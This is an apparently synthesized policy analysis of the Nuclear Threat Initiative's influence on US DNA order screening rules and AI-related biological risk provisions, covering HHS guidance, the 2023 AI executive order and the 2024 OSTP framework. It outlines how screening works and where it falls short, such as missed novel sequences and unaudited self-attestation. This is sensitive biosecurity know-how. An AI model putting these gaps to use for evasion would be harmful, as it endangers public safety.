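# NTI's influence on US policy for DNA synthesis screening and AI-related biological risk

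## NTI, DNA order screening and how influence can be judged

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organization in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks and risks from new technologies. Since 2018 this work has included synthetic DNA, which companies make from sequences submitted online and ship to laboratories around the world. Someone could use this service to build a dangerous virus, so many providers (the companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA) check both the order and the customer. NTI wants governments to make those checks compulsory. US policy has moved some way in that direction through an executive order on AI in October 2023, a screening framework in 2024 and a new national policy in November 2026. NTI asked for much of what these documents contain, but so did many others, so it is hard to establish how much NTI influenced them.

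### The organization, its money and its staff

Ted Turner, the media owner, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, founded NTI in 2001. Christine Wormuth, a former Army secretary, succeeded Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, as chief executive in November 2025. The biological program, NTI | bio, works on DNA order screening, the treaty that bans biological weapons, standards for funders of risky research, and the misuse of AI in biology. According to NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), the program spent $4.85 million of the organization's $23.2 million in 2025. Individuals supplied 47% of revenue, foundations 31%, corporations 19% and foreign governments 3%. NTI takes no money from the US government.

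Two people on NTI's list of directors have a direct stake in US screening policy. Emily Leproust is chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a large provider of synthetic DNA, and donated to NTI in 2025. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, is an honorary director, and he and NTI | bio held an event on biosecurity and AI on Capitol Hill in late 2025. NTI set up its first dedicated program for relations with Congress that year and spent about $580,000 on it.

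People also move between NTI, the government and the foundations that pay for biosecurity work. Jaime Yassif, who ran NTI | bio until the end of 2025, is the clearest example. She began as a science adviser at the Defense Department, and while there she also worked on global health security at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, then made her its first program officer for biosecurity. She recommended and managed about $40 million in grants in that role, according to NTI's *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. Open Philanthropy gave money to NTI in 2017 and 2018. When Yassif moved to NTI in 2019, Open Philanthropy gave it another $1.9 million over three years for projects that NTI hired her to carry out.

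Her successor, Jake Jordan, had worked at NTI from 2018 to 2020 and then advised two federal research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H. Hayley Severance, a senior director, came to NTI from the Defense Department, and Nathan Paxton came after working on congressional staff. Staff with this experience know how officials draft policy and whom to call, but their careers are weak evidence that any official acted on NTI's advice. Yassif's government service, for example, ended before NTI began working on synthetic DNA.

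### How a provider screens an order

A provider that follows HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) first verifies the customer's identity and checks the name against federal lists of restricted parties. Software then compares each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with known sequences to find the closest match. It does the same for each stretch of 66 amino acids in the proteins that the DNA could encode, because many different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. If the closest match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on one of two federal control lists, and the stretch does not also occur in an unregulated organism, the order contains a "sequence of concern".

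A specialist then interprets the match, and staff ask the customer for evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as a research plan, a publication record or the name of a biosafety officer. If doubts remain, the provider should refuse the order and contact the FBI. It should keep its records for at least three years.

The closest-match rule reduces false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. But it doesn't flag a sequence that resembles nothing known. In *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Williams and Kane (2023) warned that AI tools might soon design harmful sequences of that kind. HHS acknowledged this problem in its 2023 guidance and encouraged providers to develop software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

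AI also increases the need for DNA order screening. NTI's *Building a safer world through innovation, cooperation, and action* cites an April 2025 test in which AI outperformed 94% of PhD-level virologists. Wormuth argues that models now spread laboratory know-how that once took years to acquire, and that a digital design becomes physical when someone buys the DNA. If lack of knowledge no longer holds attackers back, preventing an attack depends more on controlling materials. Those controls cannot provide all the protection, but they do not need to. Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023) point out in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* that someone with the right DNA would still have to assemble a full genome and turn it into a working pathogen, both of which are difficult.

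Most of the money spent on screening goes on the specialists. Companies put the cost of screening at about $15 an order, according to HHS's *Summary of Updates in Response to Public Comments Received in 2020*, and that figure had stayed flat while the price of making DNA fell. Screening therefore takes a growing share of a provider's costs, and a rival that skips it can charge less. As Williams and Kane observe, this gives providers a reason not to screen. It also gives the companies that do screen a commercial reason to want a rule requiring every provider to screen, and some of those companies have worked closely with NTI.

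### Voluntary rules, 2010 to 2023

In 2006, journalists at the *Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a home address. In 2009, a group of DNA providers set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members must follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers. Williams and Kane estimate that the consortium covered roughly 80% of the industry by early 2023.

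The government's first standard followed in 2010, when HHS issued its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. HHS asked providers to screen customers and to look for stretches of 200 base pairs or more that indicated a regulated pathogen or toxin. The guidance did not cover RNA, single-stranded DNA or benchtop synthesizers, the machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

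HHS reopened the guidance for comment in August 2020, published a draft revision in April 2022 and issued the final version on October 13, 2023, about two weeks before the executive order on AI. The new version covers all forms of DNA and RNA. It keeps the 200-nucleotide window but recommends reducing it to 50 within three years, because laboratories have become better at joining short pieces into long ones. It also advises makers of benchtop synthesizers to vet their buyers and build sequence screening into the machines.

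All of this guidance was voluntary. HHS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), which accompanied the draft, stated that no federal law required compliance and that no federal agency made it a condition of research funding.

### What NTI had built and published by October 2023

NTI identified the misuse of synthetic DNA as a serious risk in 2018 and began a project on it with the World Economic Forum. The two organizations convened company scientists, academics and policy specialists as the Technical Consortium for DNA Synthesis Screening to design the Common Mechanism, software that any provider can use to screen orders. Because it is free, it directly addresses the cost problem. Williams and Kane thought it very promising and a possible basis for a legal requirement. They also reported that people in the field kept asking who would oversee screening and doubted whether anyone would keep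 the underlying data clean.

NTI wanted an independent body to run the software and planned to launch one, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in 2023. The launch was delayed until February 15, 2024, when NTI (2024) presented IBBIS at the Munich Security Conference. Piers Millett was its director, philanthropic donors provided its start-up money, and the Common Mechanism was its first tool. In October 2023, NTI could therefore point officials only to software in development and a plan for an institution.

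For the benchtop report of May 2023, Carter and her co-authors, two of them NTI staff, interviewed more than 30 experts, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They found that existing machines could reliably print DNA up to 200 bases long, and they expected machines that could print 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs within two to five years. A few viruses have genomes shorter than 7,000 base pairs, though most have 10,000 to 200,000. They saw a danger in these machines because a laboratory that prints its own DNA places no order for anyone to screen. They wanted manufacturers to vet buyers, to keep verifying users after the sale and, where feasible, to have each machine send its sequences to the manufacturer for screening before printing them. They argued that governments should issue voluntary guidance at once and plan for binding rules within two years.

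NTI's most direct approach to HHS came earlier, on June 28, 2022, in the Technical Consortium for DNA Synthesis Screening's *Comment on the Revised Screening Framework Guidance*. Yassif signed it, along with people from Twist Bioscience, Thermo Fisher Scientific, DNA Script and other companies. The signatories supported most of the draft. They worried most that a demanding standard would discourage providers who did not screen at all from starting, so they asked HHS to separate a simple baseline from more ambitious best practices.

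| The consortium's request, June 2022 | HHS's final guidance, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Pair the 50-nucleotide window with resources, tools and incentives | 200 nucleotides now, 50 within three years; no incentives |
| Make the wider definition of a sequence of concern, which goes beyond regulated pathogens and toxins, a best practice and not a baseline | Regulated agents now; the wider definition "as soon as it is practical" |
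| Encourage better methods for screening batches of short fragments, without prescribing one | Encouragement to screen all of a customer's orders together, with a method described |
| State that databases limited to regulated agents can circulate more openly | No such statement; security measures for databases of harmful sequences |
| Give institutions a role in controlling who uses benchtop synthesizers | Institutions should restrict access to users with a legitimate need |

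The fit is good on the definition and on benchtop machines, and poor on incentives and databases.

### Five questions for judging influence

Government policy may closely match NTI's advice because officials took that advice, reached the same view themselves, or got it from someone else. Five questions help to tell these explanations apart: whether NTI made its request early enough to matter, whether the government text matches it, whether a documented channel connects the two, whether officials credited NTI, and whether others were asking for the same thing. The 2023 HHS guidance is a convenient test case for these questions.

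Timing is mainly useful for ruling influence out. HHS's draft of April 2022 already included the 50-nucleotide window, the extension to RNA and the section on benchtop synthesizers. The consortium wrote two months later, so its letter cannot have led to those parts. The letter could have led to later changes, such as HHS's decision to put off the wider definition. However, the fact that a request came before a change does little on its own to prove that it caused the change. A letter sent after a draft may also follow years of conversation. NTI had been working on the subject since 2018, so its ideas could have reached HHS before the draft.

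A match between texts is stronger evidence of influence when it extends to wording. In HHS's *Responses to Federal Register Notice*, an unnamed industry respondent proposed that an organization should "define and document its criteria" for deciding whether a sequence is of concern. The final guidance includes that instruction and the same respondent's suggested sentence on the choice of screening method almost word for word, so HHS very probably copied the comment. The guidance resembles the consortium's letter only in policy, which is much weaker evidence because people who know a technical problem well tend to arrive at similar answers.

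A documented channel, such as testimony, a filed comment or a citation, shows that officials received a request or at least had access to it. The consortium's letter is such a channel for HHS. For Congress, the channel is an event NTI held on Capitol Hill on July 25, 2023, where Sarah Carter, the lead author of the benchtop report, told the audience that no national government required screening by law. The speakers also discussed AI tools for biological design. These records do not show whether anyone acted on what they heard. The lack of a public record does not show that NTI had no influence either, because much policy advice is given in meetings and telephone calls.

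Credit from officials is the most direct evidence of influence available, but it is scarce, and an organization's own account of its success does not count as credit. HHS named neither NTI nor the consortium in the 2023 guidance. But it named no other commenter either, and when it published the 2022 responses it replaced names with labels such as "Industry" or "Academia", so we can infer little about NTI from the omission. Public thanks also require some caution, because officials thank outside groups out of courtesy and like to show that a policy has support.

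The strongest reason to doubt claims of NTI's influence is that others were asking for the same things. In the 2020 consultation, most respondents wanted a window shorter than 200 base pairs, several suggested 40 to 50, and all wanted HHS to cover every type of DNA and RNA. HHS's summary doesn't name the respondents, so NTI may or may not have been among them. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Public Comment on Oligo Synthesis Screening* (2022) drew on a two-day workshop with academia, industry and government, and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy also commented that year. Both groups, like NTI, welcomed the extension to benchtop machines. The unnamed industry respondent had also asked HHS to narrow the required definition to regulated agents.

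So many people and groups took the same position that HHS might well have published much the same guidance if NTI had said nothing. But they were not all independent of one another. NTI had spent four years bringing companies and scientists together on this subject, and its letter was signed by several companies that might otherwise have written to HHS separately, or not at all.

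## The October 2023 executive order on AI

On October 18, 2023, five days after HHS published its final guidance, NTI's Jaime Yassif told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic that Congress should make screening compulsory. Twelve days later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It called for the first federal screening requirement, which would cover only buyers with federal research money. The order lasted less than 15 months.

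### Five requests to Congress

The hearing was about preventing future pandemics, so Yassif (2023) dealt mostly with laboratory safety, oversight of research and synthetic DNA. She mentioned AI only briefly, as one of several fast-moving technologies that create new biological risks. None of her five requests was about AI:

- The government should devote 2 to 4% of its investment in pandemic preparedness research to better biosafety, which prevents accidents, and biosecurity, which prevents deliberate misuse.
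- It should set up a dedicated, independent office to lead that work, perhaps within HHS.
- DNA order screening should become a legal requirement within two years. The law should cover both sequences and customers, and it should apply to makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as ordinary providers.
- Agencies should carry out the biosecurity plans that the government had already adopted. One of these, a Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative from 2022, did not yet appear to have any funding.
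- The US should give political and diplomatic support to IBBIS, which NTI was about to launch.

Yassif also wanted the government to help providers bear the cost of a screening law. She suggested requiring every research institution with government funding to buy DNA only from providers that screen, and benchtop synthesizers only from manufacturers that also screen. She also suggested tax incentives, grants and clearer advice on which sequences are dangerous. She said people in the DNA industry had told NTI that they would welcome some form of regulation.

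Yassif cited the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which rates 195 countries, as evidence that the US was falling short. The US scored 50 out of 100 for its oversight of dual-use research, which is useful research that could also be used to cause harm. Yassif said the main reason was that the US had no screening law. This is weak support for her request because NTI helps produce the index, including its scores, so the low score mostly reflects NTI's own view that a country should have such a law.

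### The order's biological provisions

The government published the order in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of it concerns AI in general, and DNA order screening comes in section 4.4(b). Biden's stated reason for including it was that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA. He divided the work among several agencies:

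| Agency | Task under section 4.4(b) | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP, the White House science office | Write a framework to encourage screening, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences, standard methods for checking orders and customers, and a process for reporting suspicious activity | 180 days after the order |
| NIST, the US standards agency | Begin work with industry on technical specifications, secure databases of dangerous sequences and ways to check that providers comply | 180 days after the order |
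| All agencies that fund life-science research | Require researchers, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers or manufacturers that follow the framework | 180 days after the framework |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Develop a way to stress-test providers' screening, then report on the results every year | 180 days after the framework |

On this timetable, the funding condition would apply about a year after the order. Agencies could accept a provider's own statement that it followed the framework. No outside check was required, and the DHS stress tests were the closest equivalent.

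Biden also told OSTP to draw on existing government guidance, such as HHS's, where appropriate. If NTI's consortium influenced the HHS guidance, some of that influence may have carried over into the new framework.

Section 4.4(a) ordered two studies of how AI might change biological risk. DHS had 180 days to assess whether AI could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend rules for the models that posed a danger. The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biosecurity. The study was to cover AI models trained on biological data, the risks of training such models on the government's own pathogen data, and how AI could reduce biological risks.

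Section 4.2 required developers to report on their most powerful models, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are usually much smaller than general chatbots, so the general threshold would probably have missed them. Companies with models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results, including the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them.

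Elsewhere in section 4, Biden told NIST to develop benchmarks for dangerous AI capabilities, with biosecurity as one focus, and told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce biological threats. Federal data officers had to write guidelines for security reviews of government data that could help someone make biological weapons.

### The purchasing rule without the law

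These provisions clearly match only one of Yassif's five requests, the one on screening. They do not set aside a share of pandemic research money, create a biosecurity office or mention IBBIS. They give agencies new tasks but do not fund the older plans that she wanted the government to carry out.

The order matched several of the details on screening. It covered customers as well as sequences and called for clearer criteria for deciding which sequences are dangerous. Its position on benchtop synthesizers was less clear. The funding condition referred to "manufacturers" as well as providers, but CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, listed whether the order covered benchtop machines as an open question.

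The largest difference is in the purchasing rule, which Yassif had proposed as an incentive to help providers live with a legal requirement. Biden adopted the rule without the legal requirement. *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (Science|Business, 2023) reported that the White House expected the rule to create "powerful incentives" for screening. It probably would have, since federally funded researchers buy so much DNA. But a provider willing to lose those customers could still choose not to screen, and anyone without federal money could still buy from it. CSET pointed out that the rule would cover most biological research but not a lone attacker without federal funding, and argued that closing that gap would take legislation.

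This difference may exist because Biden took only the part of a familiar proposal that he could carry out himself. Yassif was speaking to Congress, which can impose a legal duty on every provider. A president can attach conditions to research grants much more easily than he can regulate a whole industry by executive order. The difference therefore does not show that the White House considered NTI's advice and rejected half of it.

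*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the proposal to December 2006, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government, recommended tying federal funding to the use of compliant DNA vendors. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organization, made the case again in 2015, arguing that federal grantees and contractors were such a large share of US customers that the rule would give companies a strong reason to screen. A 2022 California law required the state university system to write similar purchasing guidance. The idea was 17 years old by the time Yassif testified, so its appearance in both her testimony and the order is poor evidence that one led to the other.

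### NTI's proposals for AI models

NTI published its advice on AI itself on October 30, the day Biden signed the order. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts in AI and biology. Yassif and two of the other four authors were NTI staff or consultants. The lead author, Sarah Carter, also led NTI's benchtop report.

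The experts disagreed about how dangerous AI was and which tools posed the greatest risk. Carter and colleagues concluded that chatbots could help a malicious person with little training learn about dangerous pathogens and find equipment or outside laboratories. That person would still need money, materials and practical laboratory skill. Biodesign tools, AI models that design proteins and other biological parts, required more expertise but might produce toxins or pathogens not found in nature. To catch such designs in DNA orders, the report, like HHS's guidance, called for screening software that predicts what a sequence would do.

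Its six recommendations went well beyond DNA, and the order took them up unevenly:

| NTI's recommendation | The AI order |
|---|---|
| An international AI-Bio Forum, where developers, governments and biosecurity experts would develop and share safeguards | A general promise to work with other countries on AI risks; no forum |
| Faster and more flexible national rule-making, with experiments that expire if they fail | No counterpart in the biological provisions |
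| Wide use of existing safeguards: testing before release, ways for users to report hazards, limits on harmful answers and controlled access to models | Reports on safety tests for the most powerful models, and government work on better tests; no duty to install safeguards |
| Research on whether to restrict access to biodesign tools, computing power and data | Reports on large computing clusters; a study and security reviews of government data |
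| Stronger controls on DNA orders, including a legal requirement, and customer checks by other suppliers such as automated "cloud" laboratories | Screening as a condition of federal research funding |
| Much more investment in pandemic preparedness, including AI tools for early detection | A study that would consider how AI could reduce biological risks |

The forum was NTI's most distinctive proposal. Carter and colleagues wanted it to meet regularly, set international norms and have a plan for handling information too dangerous to publish. The order's biological provisions include nothing like it. They match NTI's proposals most closely on safety testing and DNA order screening, where many others held similar positions. Leading AI developers, for example, had already promised to invest in the safety of their models, including against biological misuse.

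Biden's order went further on computing power than NTI had recommended. Carter and colleagues left open whether controls on computing power would remain useful, because developers needed less and less of it to build a capable model. They reported that some experts favored oversight of models above a certain size, but did not recommend a threshold themselves. The order's lower threshold for biological models therefore probably came from somewhere else.

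### Earlier contacts and other advisers

Neither the testimony nor the report probably prompted the provisions, given their dates. The testimony came twelve days before the signing, which is very little time to design a program for OSTP, NIST, DHS and every agency that funds life-science research. NTI released the report on the day of the signing, at an event in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit.

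However, NTI had shared its thinking with at least one White House official before then. In August 2023, Carter and colleagues held an online workshop to discuss their preliminary findings and recommendations. The list of participants includes Greg McKelvey, assistant director for biosecurity at OSTP, the office Biden would put in charge of the screening framework. This is the best evidence of how NTI could have influenced the order, because it connects an official from the responsible office with NTI's proposals about two months before the signing. There is no public record of what McKelvey said at the workshop or what he did with what he heard. The order may already have been largely drafted, and he may have been there to inform NTI as much as to learn from it.

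He would also have heard from the other participants, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as well as Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), Casagrande briefed White House officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses, and brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients from a recipe that a chatbot had given him.

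RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, has a stronger documented claim to have shaped section 4. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked at OSTP and the National Security Council, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, a month before Yassif. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) asked that DNA providers and makers of benchtop synthesizers check their customers, and that any synthetic DNA longer than about 50 base pairs be screened. He also proposed security rules for AI models above 10^26 operations, the same figure Biden used as the general reporting threshold, while Yassif's testimony contained no such figure.

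RAND also appears to have supplied text for the order. In September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, about RAND's role. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites *Politico* reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped, while a RAND spokesperson described it as providing initial recommendations for some provisions.

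Cruz opposed the order, which he portrayed as a plan to control speech, and he had reason to exaggerate RAND's role. He overstated the match when he wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent reviews before release and the option of holding back unsafe models, but the order required only reports. Even so, RAND and Cruz agree that RAND contributed to the order, and there is no comparable evidence for NTI.

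NTI and RAND were connected. Matheny and Sella Nevo, another RAND scientist, were listed as participants in NTI's workshop. Open Philanthropy, which had supported NTI's biosecurity work, gave RAND $16 million in 2023, according to Cruz's letter. Some of NTI's ideas could have reached the White House through RAND, or RAND's ideas could have reached NTI.

No official is known to have credited NTI with any part of the order, and NTI did not claim credit at the time. In *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, NTI's press release for the report, Yassif said she was "encouraged" by the order and that safeguards still had to be put in place. She told Science|Business that US standards would probably affect DNA providers worldwide because the US is one of the largest funders of life-science research. She still wanted better international rules on AI and biology.

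An April 2024 letter on gene synthesis screening from Rep. Julia Brownley's office (2024) cites the report. This shows that NTI's work was circulating among legislators, but six months too late to affect the order.

### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This ended the reporting duty for powerful AI models, including the lower threshold for biological ones, and Biden's instructions to NIST and DHS on screening. Epstein and colleagues found that by then NIST had not produced the technical specifications or the methods for checking that providers complied, and DHS had not produced the stress tests. Providers' own statements therefore remained the only assurance that they were following the rules.

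Some of the work survived the order's revocation. The revocation did not by itself withdraw the screening framework, which OSTP had issued as a separate document in April 2024. The National Academies published the study for the Defense Department, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in 2025. Lynda Stuart of the University of Washington, one of the study's two chairs, had taken part in NTI's August 2023 workshop.

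Revocation would have been much harder if Congress had passed the law that Yassif requested, since a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. The White House also lost much of its biosecurity expertise. The team had about 30 people at the end of Biden's term, according to a *Washington Post* investigation cited by The Jerusalem Post. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. NTI therefore had few specialists left there to persuade.

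## The 2024 framework for screening DNA orders

OSTP published its screening framework on April 29, 2024, six months after the AI order called for one. The framework turned HHS's voluntary guidance of October 2023 into a condition for selling DNA to federally funded researchers. Four weeks before publication, a letter from members of Congress pointed OSTP to NTI's work, but there is no sign that OSTP changed anything as a result. Several other groups can claim credit for the framework. One of them, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), had a formal role in developing the technical standards.

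### Who had to comply, and with what

Under the rule, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from companies that followed the framework. OSTP (2024) encouraged wider use but did not require it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) cited an estimate that 75% of life-science research had federal funding. By that estimate, losing federally funded customers would have hurt most companies, but about a quarter of research fell outside the rule.

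A company followed the framework by doing six things:

1. State that it follows the framework, either on a public website or to both the customer and the funding agency.
2. Screen orders for sequences of concern.
3. Check that anyone who orders such a sequence, or buys a benchtop synthesizer, has a legitimate use for it.
4. Report suspicious orders to the authorities, such as the FBI.
5. Keep screening records for at least three years.
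6. Protect its data, including customers' identities and any database of dangerous sequences.

The last five came from HHS's guidance. The first, a statement from the company, was new. The whole system depended on that statement because nobody outside the company had to confirm it was true. Twist Bioscience's statement (2024) describes the company's practices, gives an email address for questions and promises to tell federally funded customers within 72 hours if the company stops complying. Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, whom NTI also lists as a director, signed it. OSTP said it would explore independent audits but did not require any.

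NIST later gathered some evidence on how companies screened in practice. In June 2025 it began ordering DNA that contained fragments of smallpox and related viruses, first from one provider and then from others. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that providers followed up on nine of the twelve orders before supplying the DNA. The other three went through without follow-up because the provider did not screen, judged the sequence safe after screening, or recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. The result is mildly reassuring, but because the buyer was a well-known federal laboratory, it is little evidence of how the same companies would treat an unknown buyer with a plausible cover story.

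### Stricter screening from October 2026

Providers would use the 200-nucleotide window and the closest-match rule from HHS's October 2023 guidance until October 13, 2026, the date OSTP set for stricter rules to begin.

From then on, the window would be 50 nucleotides instead of 200. A long window can miss a short dangerous stretch surrounded by harmless DNA, because the closest match for all 200 nucleotides may be a harmless organism. Providers would also have to look for short pieces that a customer could join into a sequence of concern, whether in one bulk order or in several orders over time. Makers of benchtop synthesizers would have to build in screening that ran before the machine made any DNA.

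OSTP was less clear about harmful sequences from organisms on neither control list. It defined them as sequences of concern from October 2026, but told providers only to "make efforts" to screen for them. It suggested choosing these sequences based on the evidence that they cause harm, how widely people know what they do and how easily someone could misuse them. Officials from several agencies were to review the science and recommend changes before the deadline.

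These rules were further from the position of NTI's Technical Consortium for DNA Synthesis Screening than HHS's guidance had been. In its 2022 letter, the consortium had asked for batch screening to remain a best practice until better tools existed, but OSTP set a deadline for it. The consortium had also asked for incentives to accompany the shorter window. The purchasing rule did provide a commercial incentive, but it originated in the AI order, and OSTP only carried it out.

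### Revisions and a six-month delay

The funding condition was due to start in October 2024, 180 days after publication. In September, OSTP gave researchers and their institutions until April 2025 and made three other changes to the rules. An authorized representative of each company now had to sign its statement and renew it every year. Companies had to check every customer's identity, even if the order contained nothing dangerous. They could skip the legitimacy check for "exempted sequences", which meet the definition of sequences of concern but pose no known risk.

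The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide for DNA companies, gives examples of these exemptions, including genes for basic cell functions such as the bacterial gene for DNA gyrase, an enzyme that helps copy DNA. No sequence from a regulated virus qualifies for one.

The exemption addressed an old complaint from industry. In HHS's 2020 consultation, respondents named these ordinary genes as the main source of the extra cost of follow-up screening. NTI's consortium raised a related concern in 2022, noting that about 70% of known virulence factors, the traits that help a microbe cause disease, also occur in harmless bacteria. But it did not ask for an exemption. By October 2023, HHS had already suggested that providers might develop a "pass list" of safe genes, so OSTP could have arrived at the exemption without NTI.

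On May 5, 2025, only weeks after the framework's April start date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (July 2025), the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called on Congress to write the funding requirement into law, since companies have less reason to invest in screening if the next administration may drop the rule.

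### NTI's contacts in April 2024

On April 1, 2024, ten members of the US Congress, five from each party, wrote to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, about the coming framework. Five of the letter's 18 footnotes cite work by NTI or the Common Mechanism, the free screening software that NTI began. The members cited NTI's AI report only to support the point that new tools make it easier to build a pathogen from scratch. But they urged agencies to consult the experts who had produced guidance on screening, and their examples included the consortium's 2022 letter and the Common Mechanism. RAND, the Institute for Progress and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also appear in the footnotes.

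Eight days later, NTI | bio joined the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University in a comment to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress. The comment, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), recommended compulsory screening for the whole market. It also recommended an international forum on AI and biology, citing the proposal for one in NTI's AI report.

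| Request | Source | The 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|
| A secure federal database of sequences of concern, and a way for companies to share warnings about suspicious orders | Letter from Congress | Neither; NIST to develop best practices for managing databases |
| Confidential reports on stress tests twice a year | Letter from Congress | No stress tests; a promise to explore audits |
| Screening standards that match across countries | Letter from Congress | No plan for common standards, though the condition could apply to US grants abroad |
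| Screening by every provider and manufacturer | Joint comment | Only those that sell to federally funded researchers |
| A rule that every buyer must use companies that screen | Joint comment | Only federally funded buyers |
| Compulsory testing of powerful AI models for pandemic risks | Joint comment | Outside the framework's scope |

The letter is better evidence of a route by which NTI could have influenced the framework, because it went to OSTP, which was writing the framework, and referred the office to NTI's work. But OSTP did not fully meet any of the letter's three main requests. The framework binds every agency that funds life-science research, so it was probably close to final by April 1, which left OSTP little time to make changes.

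The joint comment went to a commission that was not writing the framework, only 20 days before the framework was published. It is better evidence of what NTI wanted at the time than of NTI's influence on the framework. NTI was still asking for a duty on every provider, which OSTP could not have created through funding conditions. NTI was one of four organizations behind the comment and probably not the main one. The corresponding author worked at Johns Hopkins, whose center lists the comment among its own publications in its *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

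There is no known comment from NTI to OSTP, NIST or the Commerce Department in 2024. Johns Hopkins, by contrast, sent *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* to the US AI Safety Institute in December 2024. The institute, then part of NIST, had asked for advice on biological AI models. OSTP invited feedback on the framework by email, so NTI may have contacted it privately.

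### Other claims to credit

NIST chose EBRC, a nonprofit public-private partnership, to help it develop the standards that the AI order required. NIST (2024) announced the two-year agreement on February 16, one day after NTI launched IBBIS, its new body for biosecurity standards and tools. NIST and EBRC were to collect advice from companies, universities and government agencies. According to EBRC's *Enabling Quality, Measurable Synthetic DNA Sequence Screening*, the work included a set of test sequences for checking whether a company's screening worked.

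EBRC and NIST held six online workshops and a two-day meeting, and in January 2025 they had a draft guide for providers, which appeared as an annex to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). The evidence that EBRC shaped the technical standards is therefore better than the evidence that NTI did. The evidence that EBRC shaped the framework itself is weaker, because most of this work came after April 2024. However, EBRC had also commented on HHS's 2022 draft, so both it and NTI had a chance to influence the guidance OSTP relied on.

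The idea of using federal money to make companies screen was much older than either group's work on the framework. In 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended a condition on funding, like OSTP's, rather than a duty on every provider. Self-attestation also had a precedent in the sample form that the University of California published for its DNA suppliers in April 2023.

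Panelists at a CSET event on June 6, 2024 attributed the new requirement to several years of work by researchers, biosecurity experts and DNA companies, according to CSET's summary. Sarah Carter, the lead author of NTI's AI report, cited a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, HHS's revision of its guidance, a research program at the US intelligence agency IARPA and screening that companies had already adopted voluntarily. The summary does not mention NTI.

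Carter knew NTI's work firsthand and could easily have promoted it, so this omission counts against any claim that NTI was the main force behind the framework. It does not show that NTI was unimportant, because a panelist listing a few examples is not trying to measure each group's contribution. Carter's career also makes credit hard to divide. As a consultant, she wrote for NTI and signed the consortium's letter, but she had also co-written the 2015 Venter report. If her ideas reached OSTP, they could have come through her work for either organization.

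### The Common Mechanism and the choice of software

NTI's supporters can reply that it contributed a free screening tool, the Common Mechanism, as well as arguments. A government can more easily require screening when small companies can afford it. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) presented the tool as a way to address several obstacles, including the cost of screening tools and the difficulty of adapting screening to benchtop machines. People from NTI, IBBIS and Carter's consultancy co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment.

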